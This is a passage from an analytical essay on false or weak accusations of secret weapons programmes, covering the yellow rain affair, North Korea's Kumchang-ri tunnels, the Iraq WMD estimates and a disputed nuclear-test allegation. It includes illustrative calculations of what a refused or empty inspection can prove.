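Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen in the yellow spots came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots contained the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A weapon made in a Soviet factory would have been more uniform. In April 1983 Meselson's group telephoned Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, and described the spots. Seeley concluded that they were bee droppings.

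Nobody knew then whether Asian honeybees defecated in large groups. In March 1984, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee specialist went to Thailand to find out. Near Chiang Mai they watched large numbers of bees leave their nests and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more in a few minutes. The bees flew so high that the men could hardly see them.

The following month, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*, a State Department spokesman dismissed talk of a natural explanation as "unsupported speculation". That month, a field team from the State and Defense Departments went to investigate, and a shower of droppings fell on its doctor and Hmong interpreter.

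People elsewhere had made the same mistake. In 1976 villagers in China's Jiangsu province also spoke of "yellow rain", and some said aircraft were spraying poison. Scientists from Nanjing University found local pollen and no sign of toxicity, and attributed the spots to bees. Western investigators did not learn of their 1977 article until 1983.

### Laboratories and interviews

The bees explained the yellow spots but not the toxins or the illnesses. Other laboratories could not confirm Minnesota's toxin findings. The US Army's chemical laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples, Porton Down found none in about 70, and Swedish and French defence laboratories also found none. The army and Porton both tested the sample that had given Minnesota its highest reading, 143 parts per million. Neither found trichothecenes in it, although they should have been able to detect a few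 parts per million.

Meselson and Robinson suspect contamination at the Minnesota laboratory, which had worked for years with large amounts of the same toxins. Traces left on equipment can produce a false positive. The laboratory reported toxins in nearly 40% of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. But according to an internal military report of 1987, it also reported them in 24 of 146 control subjects, or about 16%.

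The alleged victims tested positive more often, but an attack is a poor explanation for the difference. An army experiment on monkeys found that a test of this kind was useful only for about six hours after exposure, and most refugees from Laos had walked for weeks before anyone took their blood. Meselson had earlier suggested mouldy food as another possible source, and Canadian scientists found trichothecenes in five of 270 Thais who had reported no attack.

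The interviews also had problems. In October 1979 an army medical team spoke only to refugees who said they had witnessed or suffered an attack, and the team's interpreters chose which refugees it met. The questionnaire began by asking how the person's health had been "prior to this incident" and where they had been when it happened. Former officers of the Hmong army ran the camps, and some refugees hoped that helping the Americans would get them asylum. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin later examined the records of 217 interviews, most of them with Hmong, and found that only five people had described the full set of symptoms in Haig's report.

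From late 1983 the joint field team re-interviewed people and compared their accounts. One man who had said he saw six people die now said he had heard about it from others. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly taken place, and had never seen one. The team investigated 36 suspected attacks in seven months and found no medical evidence of chemical weapons in any. It generally attributed the symptoms to smoke, explosions, exhaustion or heat. In November 1985 it reported that the information from Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion, but the government never made this public.

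### The defenders

Tucker reports that Watson and two other intelligence analysts who worked on the case still stood by the accusation in 2001. Its defenders ask why bees would leave droppings only on villages that communist armies were attacking. The Jiangsu episode is a partial answer, because it shows that people far from any war could also mistake bee droppings for poison. American investigators, meanwhile, went to camps full of people who had fled air attacks and asked them about poison.

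The defenders' best scientific argument is that the toxins had decayed before the other laboratories tested for them. A US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. But the Minnesota laboratory received the sample that gave its highest reading seven months after the alleged attack. If the toxins decay so quickly, it is hard to see how so much could have been left.

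A weaker version of the charge is harder to rule out. Meselson and Robinson accept that riot-control agents such as tear gas were used. Tucker thinks that communist forces might have used some unidentified chemical, and cites a 1969 American military memorandum about four incidents in Vietnam that seemed to involve such a chemical. But although Hmong refugees collected many samples of the supposed poison, nobody ever recovered a chemical shell or rocket from Laos or Cambodia.

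The United States has never withdrawn the accusation as a whole. The administration included it in the president's first report on Soviet treaty violations in 1984 and was still repeating it in 1987 (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987). In 1991 Robert Gates, then seeking confirmation as head of the CIA, told senators that the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been false. But in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, the State Department official Ford (2020) reviewed the government's reports and quoted the 1984 finding about toxins without correcting it.

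### The return to nerve gas

The United States had unilaterally stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, although neither treaty prohibited their production. In February 1982, five months after Haig's speech, President Ronald Reagan certified to Congress that making them again was "essential to the national interest". In the new binary weapons, two less dangerous chemicals combined into nerve gas only when someone fired the shell or dropped the bomb.

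Some supporters of production used the accusation as an argument, and the timing suggests a connection, but plans for binary weapons predated the accusation. The law that required Reagan's certification dated from the mid-1970s. Bowman notes that the administration never officially linked the two issues, though he thinks the allegations may have influenced its position. *Deterring Chemical War* (1983), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues for production as a way to modernise an ageing stockpile.

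The votes in Congress also count against a strong connection. In June 1983, when the accusation still had wide support, the House of Representatives refused to pay for the weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate backs request for making nerve gas* reports that the Senate approved them a month later only because Vice-President George Bush broke a tie.

The House switched to supporting the weapons in June 1985, after the bee theory had become public, but attached conditions such as storing the two chemicals in separate states. Stars and Stripes (1985) reports that supporters often cited the Soviet threat, while opponents replied that the existing stockpile was large enough. In August 1986 the House voted 210 to 209 to delay buying the weapons until October 1987, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 750*. If the accusation had been decisive, support should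 have been strongest in 1983 and fallen as the evidence collapsed.

Production resumed in 1987. The White House (1987) justified it as a deterrent until there was a worldwide ban that inspectors could verify. The yellow rain charge probably made production easier to argue for, but a modernisation programme with its own supporters and a general fear of Soviet chemical weapons could have led to the same result without the charge.

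### Why the treaties survived

The accusation damaged the Soviet Union's reputation but did little other harm. The episode stopped at the second step of the six-step sequence, before any retaliation. The Soviet government called the charge a "malicious fabrication" and countered that American herbicides and napalm in Vietnam had created the conditions for toxic fungi to spread. Scientists thought this claim far-fetched, but it was only an accusation and required no military response.

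The United States also had little to gain from abandoning the treaties. Trichothecenes are less deadly than nerve gas, and Meselson and Robinson estimate that many of the alleged attacks would have required tons of the toxins. A government that wanted better chemical weapons could make nerve gas without breaking either treaty, so the 1969 halt was easier to give up than the convention.

Some Americans concluded that arms control with Moscow was pointless, and others, including Reagan administration officials, that future treaties needed proper verification. In August 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to "mandatory challenge inspections without right of refusal" under a future chemical weapons ban, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. Yellow rain was at most one of several reasons for this change.

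The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, also covers toxins. If someone alleges an attack, inspectors have the right to visit the site, enter hospitals and refugee camps, interview people and take their own samples. Such an inspection might have settled the 1981 accusation within months if the governments concerned had cooperated.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no independent inspection body, according to Prior (2026) in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. Compliance and verification are among the subjects still under negotiation before the 2027 review conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

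Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official, defends the decision to go public on weak evidence. He argues that thousands of lives might have been at risk and that governments cannot wait for courtroom proof. Tucker accepts a lower standard for voicing concern or requesting an inspection, but wants something close to criminal proof before states punish anyone. He also insists that any uncertainty should be only what careful work cannot resolve, a standard the yellow rain case fails.

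The United States did not always keep to the higher standard for punishment. In August 1998, after terrorists bombed two of its embassies in Africa, it fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it accused of making an ingredient of nerve gas. Its main public evidence was a single soil sample, which no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed. The strike drew heavy criticism, and the factory's owner sued.

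### A false charge against a guilty state

The Soviet Union did violate the Biological Weapons Convention. After joining it, the country ran a massive programme to develop and produce biological weapons, partly under cover of a pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Russia later acknowledged that it had inherited Soviet offensive programmes. In 1979 anthrax broke out near a suspected weapons facility in Sverdlovsk, and American officials correctly concluded that the facility was the source.

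Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, doubted the yellow rain charge. He said the Soviet Union had stopped work on toxins for battlefield use after 1973, because living germs could cover a much larger area. He could not imagine large-scale production of fungal toxins without his knowledge. But he did not know about the whole programme, and ministries kept their work secret from one another, so his testimony is strong but not conclusive evidence.

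In a single sentence, the American report of 1984 accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme and of producing, transferring and using toxins. The first charge was true, but there is no good evidence for the second. Each charge made the other easier to believe. Bowman lists the Sverdlovsk outbreak and Soviet opposition to the UN inquiry among the arguments for Soviet involvement in yellow rain, though a state may refuse inspectors because it is hiding something else.

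Such a refusal reveals little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is waging toxin warfare, a 30% chance that it is hiding only some other forbidden programme, and a 50% chance that it is hiding nothing. The state would refuse inspection 95% of the time if it had either secret, and half the time if it had none. A refusal would then raise the chance of some violation from 50% to about 66%, but the chance of toxin warfare only from 20% to about 26%.

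A state hiding a real violation also has trouble disproving a false charge. Opening Soviet laboratories to disprove the toxin story could have exposed the germ programme. The Soviet government also could not settle the matter by confessing and stopping, because it had no toxin attacks to stop. It could do so when a charge was true. After years of American complaints about a radar at Krasnoyarsk, its foreign minister admitted that the radar clearly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviets began to dismantle it. When reports of toxin attacks declined in 1983, American officials concluded that their pressure had worked, although better interviewing would also have reduced the number of reports.

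The mistake may even have helped the Soviet Union, which really was violating the ban on biological weapons. Anyone who had seen the yellow rain accusation discredited had a reason to doubt later American claims about Soviet biological weapons, including true ones.

Innocence therefore has to mean innocence of a particular charge. A state that is innocent in this sense may still see punishment as unprovoked. But if it is hiding another violation, it may also wonder whether the accuser has discovered that violation and misidentified it, and it has reason to avoid a confrontation that would bring more scrutiny. It is hard to predict whether this would make the state more cautious or more frightened, and the yellow rain case cannot settle the question because the United States never retaliated.

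If the United States had left the convention over yellow rain, its reason would have been mistaken, but the Soviet Union had been breaking the convention for years. If the US government had known the full truth in September 1981, it would have dropped the toxin charge and could have made a much more serious one.

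## Suspected secret weapons programmes in North Korea and Iraq, 1998 to 2003

Unlike Laos and Afghanistan during the yellow rain affair, North Korea and Iraq both let in inspectors, who found nothing to support the main accusation against either country. The United States suspected North Korea of building an underground nuclear reactor near the village of Kumchang-ri, and dropped the charge after its own experts explored the tunnels in May 1999. It also suspected Iraq of hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. In March 2003 it invaded before UN inspectors had finished their work, and then discovered that Iraq had given up those programmes years earlier.

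### The Agreed Framework

By the early 1990s North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon and a plant for extracting plutonium, a bomb material, from the reactor's spent fuel. In 1992 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that it had extracted 90 grams on a single occasion. Samples the inspectors wiped from the equipment indicated that it had extracted plutonium on three occasions, according to 38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea* (2018). When the agency demanded to see waste sites at Yongbyon, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Clinton administration reportedly planned an air attack on Yongbyon, although senior officials assumed the attack would start a full-scale war.

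Former President Jimmy Carter calmed the crisis by visiting Pyongyang, and in October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. Pollack (2003) describes its terms in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant and stopped building two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for more than 40 bombs a year. The United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons. It also agreed to give assurances that it would not threaten or attack the North with nuclear weapons.

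Under the framework, North Korea did not have to open undeclared nuclear sites until builders had finished a "significant portion" of the first new reactor, and that project was running years late. So when American officials became suspicious of Kumchang-ri in 1998, they had no right to inspect it.

### Buying a look at Kumchang-ri

NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* traces the suspicion to 1989, when satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines under construction. The military crew that had built Yongbyon was building them. The amount of excavated soil suggested a space big enough for a reactor, and the dams and pipes could have been part of a cooling system. FAS's *Kumchangni* reports that in October 1998 a South Korean opposition politician said the North would soon have enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year.

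None of this distinguished a reactor from other things an army might bury. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, pointed out that the country put many kinds of facilities underground. He blamed the press reports on intelligence officials who leaked them to influence policy, and advised the government to inspect the site before drawing any conclusion. But a contributor to the Nautilus Institute's *Discussion of NAPSNet Forum #21* thought that even the officials who had worked hardest for the Agreed Framework were taking the charge seriously, though the government had eventually discounted earlier reports of this kind.

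In August 1998 North Korea also fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, and some members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil. Congress eventually approved $35 million, but only if the president could certify that North Korea was not doing nuclear work outside the accord, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. Without the oil, North Korea would have had a grievance and a reason to restart its reactor, so the false suspicion could have ended the restraint without any attack.

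North Korean officials first said that the tunnels were for storing food, and asked for $300 million to let Americans see them. The United States refused to pay. On 16 March 1999, after four rounds of talks, North Korea agreed to a visit in May and further visits later, and the United States agreed to a project to improve North Korean potato farming. American officials insisted that food aid was a separate, humanitarian matter. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that Republican critics called the deal a "reward for bad behavior".

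The inspection's real cost to the United States is hard to determine. The United States gave North Korea 500,000 tons of food in 1998 and pledged 600,000 in 1999, including 400,000 tons that Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced the day before the inspectors' visit began. NTI values the 600,000 tons at about $300 million, the price North Korea originally asked. But if the United States would have repeated its 1998 donation anyway, the inspection cost it only the potatoes and the extra 100,000 tons of food, which were worth about $50 million at the same rate.

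According to the State Department's statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the 14 Americans spent two days underground after an initial tour. They crossed the complex several times by routes they chose themselves, and measured and filmed all of it. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there. The department concluded that the site did not, "at present", violate the Agreed Framework.

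Sceptics replied that satellite images had shown more vehicles and people than usual at the site before the visit, so North Korea might have removed something. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*, a State Department spokesman answered that construction had not reached the stage at which anyone would install such equipment. The measurements were stronger evidence, because removing machinery would not have changed the shape of the cavern, which the experts found unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for a plutonium plant. They accepted that North Korea could convert it with substantial modifications, so the right to return was useful. A second team found the tunnels still empty in May 2000, according to the State Department (2000).

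The inspection also helped improve relations. William Perry, President Clinton's envoy, arrived in Pyongyang the day after the inspectors left. That September North Korea promised not to test long-range missiles while talks on them continued, and the United States announced it would lift some sanctions.

### When it makes sense to pay

Offering to pay for access can also provide evidence of whether a site is innocent before inspectors arrive. Suppose that opening an innocent military site would cost a government the equivalent of $50 million in lost secrecy and pride, while opening a guilty one would cost it a programme it values at $1 billion. The government would accept $300 million to open the innocent site but not the guilty one. Payment also lets an innocent government tell its own people that it sold access rather than gave in to pressure.

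Critics object that paying for access encourages governments to dig suspicious holes. That would be a danger if the payment were far above the cost of digging and the buyer paid every year. It is one reason to pay in goods that the buyer might have given anyway. A guilty government may also empty the site and still take the payment, so the method works much better for things that are hard to move or disguise, such as a reactor, than for a laboratory that fits into a few rooms.

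### The charge that ended the framework

In the summer of 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was secretly trying to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. This charge had a better basis, because North Korea had been buying large quantities of material for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had promised in a 1992 declaration with South Korea not to have enrichment facilities. The Agreed Framework committed it to implement that declaration. Pollack points out, however, that North Korea had no working plant to declare, and that light-water reactors also run on enriched uranium.

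John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the finding "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". In October 2002 his colleague James Kelly presented the charge in Pyongyang. According to the American account, North Korean officials denied it and then admitted it. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, later wrote that Kelly's instructions were so strict that he could not fully explore what might have been an offer to negotiate. Both governments then abandoned their commitments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, resumed making plutonium and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

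The CIA had said that the enrichment plant could be fully operational by the middle of the decade. According to 38 North, the officials who expected it to take ten years were right. North Korea did not reveal an enrichment plant at Yongbyon until 2010 (38 North, *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021*, 2021). So the two governments gave up a working freeze on plutonium because of a uranium programme that was still years from producing a bomb. Joel Wit, a former State Department official who helped with the 1990s negotiations, argues in a recent book that the United States did not have to walk away, according to The Washington Times (2026). The head of the IAEA now estimates that North Korea has a few dozen warheads (*North Korea Now Has Few Dozen Warheads, New Enrichment Facility*).

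### The case against Iraq

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Sanctions were to continue until Iraq complied. UN inspectors worked there until December 1998, when they left shortly before American and British aircraft bombed the country.

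In September 2002, as Congress debated a new war with Iraq, senators asked the intelligence agencies for an estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies had never devoted a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of report, to the subject. They finished this one within weeks. Its *Key Judgments* (2002) state flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that unless stopped it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade.

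The evidence was weaker than these conclusions suggest. The agencies admitted they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. The nuclear judgment relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges, though the Energy Department's experts thought they were poorly suited to that use. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, and called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The CIA released a public version of the estimate a week before Congress voted, and the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) argues that this version misrepresented the agencies' findings.

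Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for the other weapons, said that Iraq was cooperating more actively but had left open many questions that would take months to resolve. The invasion began on 20 March.

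The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team under Charles Duelfer in its later stages, then searched the country and questioned its captured leaders. Its report of 2004, known as the Duelfer report, has a section called *Regime Strategic Intent*, which finds that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended but had no written plan for doing so. The findings on the weapons themselves look like this beside the earlier claims:

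| | US estimate, October 2002 | UN inspectors, March 2003 | Duelfer report, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: programme restarted, weapon likely by 2007 to 2009 | No evidence of a revival | Programme ended in 1991, no concerted effort to restart it |
| Chemical | Production renewed, 100 to 500 tons in stock | No stockpile found, old stocks not fully accounted for | Undeclared stockpile destroyed in 1991, no credible sign of new production |
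| Biological | All key parts active, with mobile production plants | No evidence of mobile plants, old stocks not fully accounted for | Programme abandoned around 1995 |
| Missiles | Some beyond the 150 km limit, perhaps a few dozen hidden Scuds | One type over the limit, destruction under way | Longer-range designs, no Scuds found |

Like the Soviet Union in 1981, Iraq was innocent of the main charge but guilty of other violations. The missiles were a real violation. Iraq had also hidden a set of intelligence service laboratories that tested poisons, and it kept giving the UN information that it knew to be false.

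### Why Iraq could not clear itself

Because Iraq had lied about its weapons programmes, it was hard to believe when it later told the truth. It hid much of its weapons work from the first inspectors, and admitted more after Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and a senior official, defected in 1995. Its admissions included having once hidden Scud missiles, which it said it had destroyed by late 1991. The UN could not verify this at the time, though the Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence against it. Confessing made Iraq's position worse, because the UN responded with more suspicion and more intrusive inspections.

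American analysts had also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a weapons programme. Kenneth Pollack recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that when he worked at the CIA, its technical analysts thought Saddam was much further from a nuclear weapon than inspectors found after the Gulf War. That error gave the agencies a reason to fear missing another programme.

Iraq had also destroyed the evidence that could have helped it. In 1991 its leaders decided not to declare the biological weapons programme and ordered officials to erase all trace of it. Iraq later said it had once had 157 biological bombs. In 2004 the Survey Group, backed by an occupying army, controlled the sites and held many of the people responsible. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of the bombs, but it could not account for the other 25 and was not sure that the original number was right. Iraq therefore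 could not have settled the question with any declaration in 2002.

An accuser could reasonably treat the missing records as a bad sign. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that a state has forbidden weapons. It expects a disarmed state to produce convincing records 60% of the time, and an armed one to forge them 10% of the time. If no convincing records appear, the chance that the state is armed rises to 90%. The calculation is sound, but its result is misleading if the state destroyed its records along with its weapons.

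Saddam also had a reason to leave some doubt about whether he had weapons. According to Dupuis, in *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a Pentagon study of captured documents found that he wanted one audience to believe the weapons were gone and another to believe he still had them. He thought chemical weapons had helped save him in the war with Iran in the 1980s, and he feared that Iran or Israel might attack if they knew he had none. In captivity he said he had hidden his disarmament from Iran and had assumed the CIA would see through the bluff, according to CBS News' *U.S. invasion of Iraq 20 years later*. The bluff also worked within Iraq, where many senior officers were unsure until late 2002 whether the country had such weapons, as RFE/RL reported. An American spy who recruited one of those officers could have received a sincere but false report.

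Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, gives an explanation that depends less on bluffing. Iraq's leaders never settled on how much to reveal, because new admissions made the UN less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. They also had trouble controlling their subordinates. This better explains the confused mixture of disclosure and obstruction. Fear of Iran explains why Saddam did not try harder to end the confusion.

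By late 2002, Saddam Hussein was ordering officers to cooperate fully so that President George W. Bush would have no excuse for war, but American officials took even this for deception. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented an intercepted conversation to the United Nations as proof of concealment. In it, one Iraqi commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. The Pentagon study concluded that the Iraqis were clearing away the last traces of old weapons, as a state obeying the UN would also do.

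### What an empty search can prove

At Kumchang-ri, the United States had to find out whether a particular set of tunnels contained a reactor or a plutonium plant. In Iraq, it wanted to know whether there were forbidden weapons anywhere in a country about the size of California. Some illustrative numbers show what difference this makes, and how much depends on the accuser's opinion of its rival's ability to hide things:

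| | Chance of a violation before the search | Chance that inspectors would find it | Chance of a violation after they find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known tunnel complex | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| A whole country, weapons hard to hide | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| A whole country, weapons easy to hide | 80% | 10% | 78% |

In the last row, even perfect inspections would hardly change the accuser's mind. American analysts were close to this position. They believed they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's programmes because of its "vigorous denial and deception", so they already had an explanation for a search that found nothing. A state accused of a secret AGI project would also have to prove that no such project existed anywhere in the country.

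Better access alone could not have closed this gap. Inspectors in Iraq in 2003 could go almost anywhere, while the Americans in North Korea were allowed to visit only one site. The Kumchang-ri agreement helped by setting out in advance what the inspectors could do and when they could return. No one had defined when the search in Iraq would be complete, and Debs and Monteiro, two political scientists at Yale, write that the United States wanted incontrovertible evidence of disarmament.

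The United States, the accuser in both cases, also had different interests in each. The Clinton administration described the inspection as essential to saving the Agreed Framework, and a clean result would help it keep the fuel oil money. It therefore had a motive to accept such a result, perhaps too easily, though the measurements and the second visit make an error unlikely. The Bush administration had publicly committed itself to the claim that Iraq was armed, and contrary findings from the inspectors would have undermined its case for war.

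### Whether inspections could have prevented the war

Debs and Monteiro think that the invasion can make sense as a rational response to uncertainty. In their theory, a state that is considering whether to build nuclear weapons knows that a rival may attack before it finishes. If the rival could see everything, it would never need to attack, because the threat would be enough. When it may miss a secret programme, it may attack on suspicion and sometimes hit a state that has no programme at all. The simplest version of its choice is to attack if

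chance that the rival is arming × harm if it succeeds > cost of war.

If a nuclear-armed Iraq would do 100 units of harm and a war would do 10, a 10% chance of a nuclear-armed Iraq is enough to justify war. Debs and Monteiro connect the timing of the war to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which made American leaders more worried about threats they might not detect and about Iraq giving a bomb to terrorists. They cite the "one percent doctrine", attributed to Vice-President Dick Cheney, of treating unlikely disasters as certain. If an accuser starts out 80% sure of a rival's guilt, an inspection that finds nothing can lower that belief below 10% only if the inspectors had at least a 97% chance of finding any weapons. Lowering it below 1% would require a chance of about 99.7%.

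This theory explains why the United States feared Iraqi weapons better than it explains why the invasion began in March 2003. The inspectors were reducing the uncertainty that causes war in the theory, and Blix was asking for months more to continue. Supporters of the invasion could reply that Iraq had readmitted the inspectors only because of the army in the Gulf, which could not wait there indefinitely. Even so, a government worried mainly about what it did not know should have put a high value on another few months of inspections.

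Many people concluded that the Bush administration wanted war whatever the inspectors found. The National Security Archive describes frantic military planning throughout 2002, with Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld pressing to be ready before the end of the year. This planning was under way before Congress received the estimate in October, so the estimate cannot have caused it. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* describes the debate that began in 2002 as "not over weapons, but over war". But governments also make threats credible by planning for war, and this threat did bring the inspectors back.

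Historians still disagree about the main motive for the invasion of Iraq. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which thinks it was fear of Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks it was to preserve American dominance and spread democracy. The fear was at least partly sincere. Duelfer, who had years of experience inspecting Iraq, expected to find more than he did, according to PBS (2004). Many officials also seem to have stopped treating the weapons as an open question. Kenneth Pollack takes a reasonable middle position. He thinks the agencies overestimated the programmes and the administration stretched their estimates to argue for immediate war.

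If the United States had known the truth about Iraq's weapons in October 2002, the administration would have lost its main public argument for war, and Congress and Britain probably would not have supported an invasion that year. On the hegemony school's account, the administration might have looked for another reason. Saddam's incentives depended on which school was right. If war would come whether or not he cooperated, cooperating gained him nothing and might reveal his weakness to his enemies. But he did not seem to think war was inevitable. A former CIA officer said in The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* that shortly before the invasion, Iraqi officials still believed they could make a deal.

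### An invasion instead of a spiral

In the six-step sequence, the accused hits back after the accuser retaliates. Iraq's government could hardly do so, and it fell within weeks. The October estimate had warned that Iraq, if invaded, might use chemical weapons against American troops or try to attack the United States itself. Iraq used no chemical weapons against the troops because it had none to use. Most of the harm came later, during years of fighting against insurgents. By the time American forces left, 4,486 of them had died, along with 318 allied troops and untold thousands of Iraqis, according to Time.

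North Korea was much more dangerous to attack than Iraq because it had artillery within range of Seoul, the South Korean capital, and 37,000 American troops were stationed in the South. Debs and Monteiro add that a nuclear-armed North Korea would change less than a nuclear-armed Iraq, because the United States already had few ways to coerce North Korea. In the simple version of the choice, if war would do harm of 80 and a nuclear-armed North Korea harm of 50, even certainty that North Korea was seeking nuclear weapons would not justify an attack. The United States therefore negotiated with North Korea, even though it had a nuclear programme, and invaded Iraq, which had none.

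A war against a state falsely accused of having secret weapons carries little risk for the accuser, because the state does not have those weapons to use in its defence. The accuser can therefore act on weak evidence. When the two sides are equally strong, the accuser has more reason to check first, but a mistake can do more damage because the accused can fight back.

### What North Korea concluded

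During the crisis of 2002 and 2003, North Korea repeatedly cited Bush's description of it as part of an "axis of evil" and his doctrine of pre-emptive attack to justify leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April 2003, soon after the invasion of Iraq, its foreign ministry said the war showed that disarming through inspections provokes war instead of preventing it. In *Lessons Learned from the North Korean Nuclear Crises*, Hecker quotes North Korea's later explanation that it built nuclear weapons to protect its sovereignty and right to exist.

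These statements show what North Korea wanted others to believe about its motives. North Korea had started buying centrifuge material well before the invasion of Iraq and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty two months before it, so the war probably did more to confirm its decision to pursue nuclear weapons than to cause that decision.

North Korea's behaviour towards inspectors is better evidence. In 2007 it agreed to disable its plutonium facilities and declare its nuclear programmes, with verification left for a later stage. In 2008 the United States asked for verification early, and kept North Korea on its list of state sponsors of terrorism until it agreed. North Korea called this an "outright violation", stopped disabling the facilities and barred the IAEA from Yongbyon. A compromise that October restored the agreement for a few weeks, until the two sides disagreed over whether inspectors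 could take environmental samples, which North Korea compared to a house search. Similar samples had exposed its false declaration in 1992.

38 North's *The Incoherence of the Policymakers* (2025) attributes North Korea's resistance to open-ended inspections to institutional memory. At the Hanoi summit in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered the whole Yongbyon complex, a large but clearly defined site. President Donald Trump also wanted the deal to include a second enrichment plant, at Kangson, and the two leaders did not reach an agreement.

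## Accusations of secret nuclear tests in 1997 and 2026

Inspectors can go and look for a hidden reactor, as the Americans did at Kumchang-ri, but a nuclear test is over in an instant. If the test is small and underground, the only trace to reach other countries may be a faint tremor much like an earthquake's. In August 1997 the United States suspected Russia of testing a nuclear weapon in the Arctic, and took eleven weeks to drop the charge. In February 2026 it accused China of a secret test in June 2020. Nobody has publicly proved or disproved that charge, which has become part of the argument over whether the United States should resume testing.

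### A ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. According to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation that monitors it, 187 states have signed, but the treaty takes effect only when 44 listed states have all ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States and China. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023 (Stone, 2026, *Can it Be An Earthquake?*). States that have signed are still supposed not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but voluntary moratoria are the main restraint on the big nuclear powers. Moscow declared one in 1990, the United States last tested in 1992, and China's last acknowledged test was in 1996.

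The CTBTO runs 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities. They record seismic waves, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. The organisation shares the data but does not rule on whether an event was a nuclear test. The Columbia University geologist Sykes (1997) writes in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* that the United States and some other countries insisted during the negotiations on leaving that judgment to governments. A government that accuses another of testing therefore also judges whether a test took place.

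The treaty has ways to settle a dispute. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) lists formal requests for clarification, on-site inspections, and voluntary notice of any non-nuclear explosion larger than 300 tonnes of TNT. None of these is available until the treaty takes effect.

Outside observers also find it hard to tell where permitted work ends. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to blow apart a little plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty allows this, and the United States does it in tunnels at its old test site in Nevada. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) says that all the negotiating states understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining reaction, however small. But *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (Rodgers and Bermudez) points out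 that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and the dividing line is technically difficult to draw.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Seismologists first estimate where a tremor occurred from the times its waves reached different stations. A tremor far out at sea is unlikely to be a bomb. The estimated location can be accurate to about 10 km with several stations around the source, but is much rougher with only one.

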